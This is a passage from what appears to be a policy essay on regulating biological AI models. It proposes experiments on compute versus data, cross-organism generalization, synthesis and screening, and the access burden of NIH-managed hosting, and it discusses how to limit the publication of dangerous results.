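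The first question is what makes a biological model more capable. Researchers could train one series of models that differ only in compute and another that differ only in data, then compare them on the same tasks. If compute mattered most, the case for a compute threshold would be much stronger than it is now. Aharony notes that larger biological models don't consistently beat smaller ones, so that result seems unlikely.

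It is also unclear how far a model's abilities carry over from one group of organisms to another. All life shares some ancestry, so a model might learn a good deal about viruses it has never seen. Researchers could check this by withholding whole families of harmless viruses from training and then testing the model on them. Poor results would support the data levels. If the model did well, restricting a few datasets would achieve little, and the case for testing the models themselves would be stronger.

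It is also unclear whether specialized models will matter for long. General-purpose models may learn to work directly with DNA, in which case a law like the FRONTIER Act might eventually cover most of the danger. So far they can operate some biological tools, which is different from replacing them. Regular comparisons of a language model alone, a specialized model alone and the two together would show whether specialized models are becoming less important.

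Supporters of regulating only synthesis think that making a pathogen is the hard part, and that better designs won't do much to change that. Larger laboratory trials with harmless microbes could test this if they included experienced biologists as well as novices and repeated the work with automated equipment. Researchers should run a similar experiment on screening, making safe stand-ins for AI-altered proteins to see how often a sequence can change enough to escape detection and still work.

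The burden on science can also be measured, although people usually argue about it without numbers. NIH could offer free managed hosting to a few dozen laboratories and record how long users waited, how many legitimate users were refused, and where they worked. If nearly everyone got access within a day, the objection about burden would be much weaker.

Some results would be dangerous to publish, such as a ranking of which data most improves a model's ability to design human viruses. Aharony suggests using biological stand-ins where possible and restricting who sees the rest. Those restrictions would make it harder for outside scientists, who would have to follow a new rule, to check the evidence behind it.
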